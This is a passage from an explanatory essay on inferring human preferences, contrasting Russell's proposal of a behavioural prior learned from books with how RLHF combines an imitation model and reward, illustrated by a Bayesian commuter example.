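LEOPARD's demonstrators were programs trained on the true reward, so they had no habits or false beliefs. The comparisons came from a program whose random errors followed the Boltzmann formula exactly. The experiment therefore shows how well the two sources combine when both behaviour models are nearly right, but not whether a few comparisons would correct a large, biased record of real people's behaviour, the case where combining them would matter most.

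### Books as a prior

Russell proposes using the large supply of behaviour more modestly, to build a general prior from books that is then refined for each person. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he points out that novels show characters making choices and sometimes explain their motives directly. For example, a novelist who writes that a woman walked to the bus stop without thinking has labelled the trip as a habit, which a travel card record can't do.

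He also describes how one more observation can change the interpretation of a whole scene. A man who takes money from a cash machine seems to want money. If he steps back and does it all again, he may be trying to get round the withdrawal limit. If there is a camera crew behind him, he is an actor. A machine with a good general prior would consider all three explanations possible before observing him.

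RLHF, the usual way of training a chat assistant, also starts with a great deal of writing and adjusts the result with people's judgments. It multiplies the probability of each answer under a model trained to imitate that writing by the exponential of the answer's reward, just as Bayes' theorem multiplies a prior by a likelihood. But the imitating model's probabilities describe what people are likely to write, whereas Russell's prior would describe what they are likely to want.

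The two also treat small amounts of evidence differently. Suppose the writing suggests that commuters are on average indifferent between cycling and the bus, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between people. The observer asks one commuter eight times, and she chooses cycling five times. By Bayes' theorem, his estimate of her Δ moves only to 0.08. If she chooses cycling 249 times out of 400, it moves to 0.45. A reward model fitted to her answers alone would put Δ at about 0.5 in both cases. With a fixed drift penalty of weight 1, an assistant that began at even odds would then recommend cycling about 62% of the time in either case.

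Ordinary RLHF fits a single best-guess reward model to everyone's answers. An assistant that kept a range of possible reward functions for each user could detect when it was too uncertain about her preferences and ask her about them. Bıyık and colleagues' robot does this on a small scale, using a few demonstrations instead of a large collection of behaviour data.

The width of the prior matters a great deal. If the observer learns from the books how much commuters vary, the width stays at 0.3 however much he reads, and a few hundred answers from one commuter can outweigh the prior. If he instead treated 10,000 other people's choices as her own, her 400 answers would hardly count, and he would take an average habit in the books for something she wanted.
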